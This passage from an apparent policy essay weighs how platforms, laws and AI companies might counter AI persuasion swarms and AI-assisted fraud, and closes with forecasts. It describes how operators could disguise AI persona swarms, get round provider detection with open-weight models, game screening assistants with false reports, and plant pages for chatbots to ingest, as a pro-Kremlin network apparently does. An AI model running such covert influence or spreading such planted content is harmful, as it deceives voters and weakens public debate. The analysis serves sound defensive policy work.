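Filters can cope with varied wording if the messages still have some feature in common. In spam this was the offer, which Tow's AI model still detects. A romance scammer may not mention an investment for weeks but must eventually propose one, so a filter that can process the whole conversation has something to detect. But a political persuader's pitch is an opinion that many real people also hold, so a filter that removed every message in favor of a candidate would mostly silence that candidate's supporters.

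Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan constantly for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. This would not require platforms to judge what is true. The researchers concede that operators could train a swarm of AI accounts to imitate a real grassroots movement, whose members also tend to post about the same thing at once.

Such a detector's flags would also be wrong more often than a spam filter's were. Suppose it catches 90% of AI comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If AI personas write 1% of a platform's comments, then in every million comments it flags 9,000 written by AI and 19,800 written by people, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. In 2005, by Levine's estimate, 80% of email messages were spam. If a spam filter had the same error rates, only about one in 180 of the messages it flagged would have been legitimate.

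A persuader can disguise what he writes more easily than how many people he contacts. At Wisconsin's reply rate, he has to contact about 110 strangers for each conversation. Few ordinary people ever do that, and a messaging service can count the strangers he contacts without reading his messages. This count is no help when voters ask a chatbot their own questions, and it is little help when an account only replies to public posts.

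Rules that make accounts scarce complement this kind of detection. A $1.02 WhatsApp account adds about 56 cents to the cost of each conversation if it lasts for 200 first messages, and $5.61 if it lasts for only 20. If 5% of conversations change a vote, the account adds $11 or $112 per vote. The higher figure exceeds Chen and colleagues' estimate for recruiting people openly with adverts, so an operator would have little reason to work covertly.

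The same expense would matter little to an investment scammer. At 2025's average reported loss of about $118,500, even one success in 1,000 conversations would bring in an average of more than $100 per conversation. Account rules may therefore deter covert persuaders more than scammers, while payment controls do the opposite.

### When the sender is genuine and no money changes hands

Authentication worked best against impersonators, like the consultant behind the fake Biden calls. The AI texts in Wisconsin didn't require impersonating anyone. Naming the sender also doesn't correct the false claims that Hackenburg and colleagues found in highly persuasive chatbots. It does give journalists and opponents somebody to hold responsible, but being held responsible matters much less to a group that dissolves after election day than to a party that will run again in two years.

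A more basic problem with liability is that nobody can refund a vote the way a bank can refund £5,000. The ballot is secret, and a voter who changed her mind usually can't tell which of a hundred messages persuaded her.

Lawmakers can get around this by setting a fixed penalty for each contact, as American telephone law does with its $500 for each illegal call. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They had to pay about $5.1 million under that law, according to the Associated Press report *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). No one had to prove that the calls had kept anyone from voting. If a similar law covered undisclosed AI conversations and one person in 1,000 collected $500, it would add 50 cents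 to the average cost of a conversation, ten times the cost of the computing.

Before the persuasion starts, somebody also pays the firms that sell fake accounts, clicks and ready-made campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues consider this market a practical target. They suggest that platforms stop paying for content that swarms have spread, discount fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse.

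This resembles what Visa did to the spam pharmacies' banks, but the platforms have mixed motives because fake accounts inflate the engagement that brings in revenue. A government agency that builds its own accounts would also avoid much of the pressure.

### Where American law exempts politics

American rules on unwanted messages mostly regulate selling. The CAN-SPAM Act covers only commercial email, and political campaigns may contact numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. However, political robocalls and automated texts to mobile phones generally need the recipient's prior consent, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*. Political robocalls to home landlines need no consent, but the FCC limits them to three in any 30 days.

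Campaigns can text mobile phones without consent because most modern texting systems do not count as autodialers, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Often a person clicks "send" for each message. In May 2026 Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to rule that a system is an autodialer if the person only clicks, thousands of times an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on the idea. At 3,000 texts an hour and $20 an hour in wages, the clicking costs two-thirds of a cent per text, so it hardly limits volume. Requiring consent first would limit volume a great deal, but courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law.

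But the same notice covers a petition to loosen the rules. On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices on mobile phones without consent. Callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days. The group argues that landline rules already work this way, and that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

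Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an AI in a live conversation could make false promises about a candidate. The petition was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterms, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

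The waiver could cut the cost of persuasion more than any improvement in the models. An answered recording costs about a quarter of a cent. If recordings drew replies at Wisconsin's rate, getting one person to talk would cost about 28 cents, compared with $3.30 by text at three cents a message. People may well hang up on a recording more readily than they ignore a text, but the response rate would have to be 12 times lower to cancel the saving.

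The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices seems to apply to political calls to mobile phones, since Club for Growth would not otherwise need a waiver. Some lawyers doubted that the ruling applied to political calls. Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's note on the ruling, pointed to the telephone law's many exemptions for noncommercial calls.

The Constitution limits how far lawmakers can go beyond these rules. Courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising, and they are most suspicious of laws that target the content of a message. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material, leaving only a disclosure requirement for audio.

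Rules about how a message is delivered have held up better in court. When the American Association of Political Consultants challenged the ban on robocalling mobile phones without consent, the Supreme Court in 2020 struck out an exception for collecting government debts and kept the ban. A consent rule for AI calls therefore stands a much better chance than a ban on manipulative arguments, which would also need a definition of manipulation that didn't cover many human campaigners.

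### Laws that make bots identify themselves

California has had a bot law since July 2019, but it is narrow. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law applies only when someone trying to make a sale or influence a vote intends to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its message. An undisclosed bot that makes accurate arguments for a candidate may therefore be legal. The law also covers only accounts whose posts are all or substantially all automated, and it exempts the platforms.

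California's AB 410 would have put duties on anyone who uses a bot "to autonomously communicate with another" (ETO AGORA, *California AB 410*, 2025). A committee shelved the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025).

In the Federal Register (2024), the FCC proposed a national rule requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated. The political consultants' association AAPC objected in *The Future of Political Texting* that the wording would burden every phone campaign that uses AI, including those that aren't deceptive. The privacy group EPIC wanted disclosure and explicit consent for AI calls that hold a conversation or clone someone's voice, and an exemption for disabled people who speak through a device.

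The European Union has gone much further. Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, although lawmakers postponed most of the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are talking to one, unless it is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect, a duty that applied to older systems from December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities handle most enforcement.

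The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) include bots on social networks among the systems covered by these duties. The Commission expects an AI agent to reveal whom it is acting for as well as what it is. A vague reference to an "assistant" isn't enough, so the Wisconsin group's "virtual assistant" might have fallen short. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks. The models that Gressel and colleagues tested failed to do so, and regulators could easily repeat that test.

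Exemptions for human review leave a large gap in the disclosure rules. A message needs no disclosure if a person has properly reviewed and sent it, and published AI text about politics needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance. An operation could employ a few editors to qualify for these exemptions, or falsely claim to have them.

Since October 2025, separate EU rules have also required political adverts to carry a label and name their sponsor, and have restricted the use of personal data to target them. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply. European parties therefore lost what may be the cheapest way to change a vote, which gives them more reason to try AI conversation.

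Labeling messages as AI-generated will probably not make them much less persuasive, since disclosure made no difference in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. Labels should matter more in romance scams, where victims have to believe they are talking to a person, but scammers are also the least likely to label their messages.

### Newer proposals and their weak points

Proof of personhood is an attempt to make identities scarce again. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that governments or other trusted bodies give each person a single digital credential. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes how a user could keep it on a phone and use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it is valid without revealing whose it is. A website could then allow only one account per person, which would stop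 people from running five accounts from one SIM card.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity. Good cryptography can protect the dissidents, but it cannot stop people from renting out their credentials, which prove that a person exists but don't show who wrote a message. If people would lend theirs for $20 a month, a thousand accounts would cost $20,000 a month, while a thousand American accounts today cost about $260, paid once. That would be too expensive for anyone who needs disposable accounts, but it is only a tenth to a fifth of what the Russian agency spent on its American project. A covert operator might worry more about the thousand lenders than the money, since any of them could expose the operation.

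A simpler idea, suggested by Schroeder and colleagues, is to charge a symbolic subscription fee for accounts. But at $1 each, a thousand long-lived personas would cost only $1,000 a month. The same fee would shut out many people in poor countries, as email postage would have done.

Limits on how many strangers a new account may contact do not affect most users. With a limit of ten a day, an account would get about one reply every 11 days, and matching Wisconsin's 10,000 conversations in three weeks would take more than 5,000 accounts. The main objection is that the limits also hinder new tenants' groups and unknown local candidates, who have to approach strangers quickly, while a patient operator can avoid the limits by letting accounts age before using them.

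Lawmakers could instead require AI companies to detect persuasion campaigns that use their models. Every conversation may differ, but the operator's instructions to the model usually stay much the same. Recipients can't see those instructions, but the company can, so it can look for repeated text as filters once did. Anthropic found a service with more than 100 political personas, which suggests that this can work. Schroeder and colleagues also want developers to use standard tests to measure how persuasive new models are.

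The obvious way around such a duty is to use an open-weight model, since even small ones can be persuasive. Even if switching tripled the cost of computing to 15 cents a conversation, an operator's cost per persuaded voter recruited on Prolific would rise only from $48 to $50. The EU's disclosure rules have a related gap, since they apply to a finished chatbot built on an open model but not to a developer who provides only the model.

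Requiring companies to detect covert campaigns would therefore catch mainly careless operators. Companies would also have to read political conversations and try to distinguish covert campaigns from lawful ones that give their chatbots nearly identical instructions.

The duty also wouldn't help if the company slanted the answers itself. Outsiders can check a public chatbot for slant by asking it the same question hundreds of times and comparing the answers, but they can't check private messages this way.

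The remaining proposal is to give recipients their own AI. An assistant on someone's phone could read messages that WhatsApp cannot, follow a new friendship for weeks, and warn its owner when the friend mentions an investment. It would also avoid EPIC's objection to phone networks using AI to listen in on calls. Schroeder and colleagues propose a milder version for social media, "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them.

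Senders would certainly try to beat these assistants. Cutwail's customers could test their drafts against a spam filter, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to file false reports that protect their own posts and get their opponents' posts blocked. The strongest objection is that whoever controls an assistant that decides which political arguments reach its owner has more power over opinion than any of the senders it screens. Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot's slant on the subject being discussed does shift people's views. The owner and the assistant's maker want much the same thing when it comes to fraud, so screening looks far more promising against fraud than in politics.

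### Predictions for fraud

I predict that the FBI's figures for 2027, due in spring 2028, will show more investment fraud complaints and a lower average loss than in 2025, when there were 72,984 complaints and the average loss was $118,500. Implausible advance-fee letters screened out people who weren't worth a scammer's time to talk to. AI makes those conversations less work, so scammers can now pursue more of these people, including many with less to lose. Fewer complaints or a higher average loss would refute the prediction. It could easily fail, because scammers may also use AI to take more from their richest victims.

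UK Finance will count fewer than 10,000 cases for 2027 in which criminals posed as the police or the victim's bank. The number had fallen to about 5,900 by 2025 as banks improved their checks and warnings. AI makes such impersonation cheaper and more convincing, but the checks and warnings apply to the payment, which the victim still has to make. If the count passes 10,000, scammers have probably learned to talk customers past the checks.

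### Predictions for politics

By the US election of November 7, 2028, campaigns that text a million or more people to offer an AI conversation will typically get replies from fewer than 0.9% of them, the reply rate in Wisconsin in 2026. Overuse has already made ordinary campaign texts less effective, and cheap AI conversations will add to the number of texts people receive. This prediction is wrong if half or more of the reply rates published for such campaigns are 0.9% or higher.

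No randomized experiment published by the end of 2028 will find that AI conversations begun by unsolicited texts or calls shift voting intentions by more than 0.2 percentage points among everyone contacted. As a precedent, the Russian tweets of 2016 reached millions of people without a measurable effect on their votes. At Wisconsin's reply rate of about 0.9%, a five-point effect on those who reply is only 0.045 points among everyone contacted, and doubling both the reply rate and the effect gives 0.18. An experiment whose whole margin of error lies above 0.2 points would refute this prediction. It would have to be large, because reliably detecting even a one-point effect takes roughly 80,000 people unless the researchers also measure opinions beforehand.

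Experiments published by the end of 2027 will show that labels like those the EU requires reduce AI's persuasive effect by less than a quarter. The closest parallel is caller authentication, since robocallers got their calls signed and kept calling. A label likewise identifies the speaker without changing the argument. A single preregistered experiment with at least 3,000 participants would refute this prediction if it showed a clear reduction of a quarter or more.

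By the end of 2028, an AI company, platform or government will document a covert operation that changed what a major chatbot told people about a candidate. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently for AI systems to collect. Pages planted this way reach voters who have already asked a chatbot a question, much as the highest-earning pharmacy affiliate advertised on the web, where people were already looking for pills. The prediction fails if nobody has documented such a case by the deadline, although an operation could have worked unnoticed.
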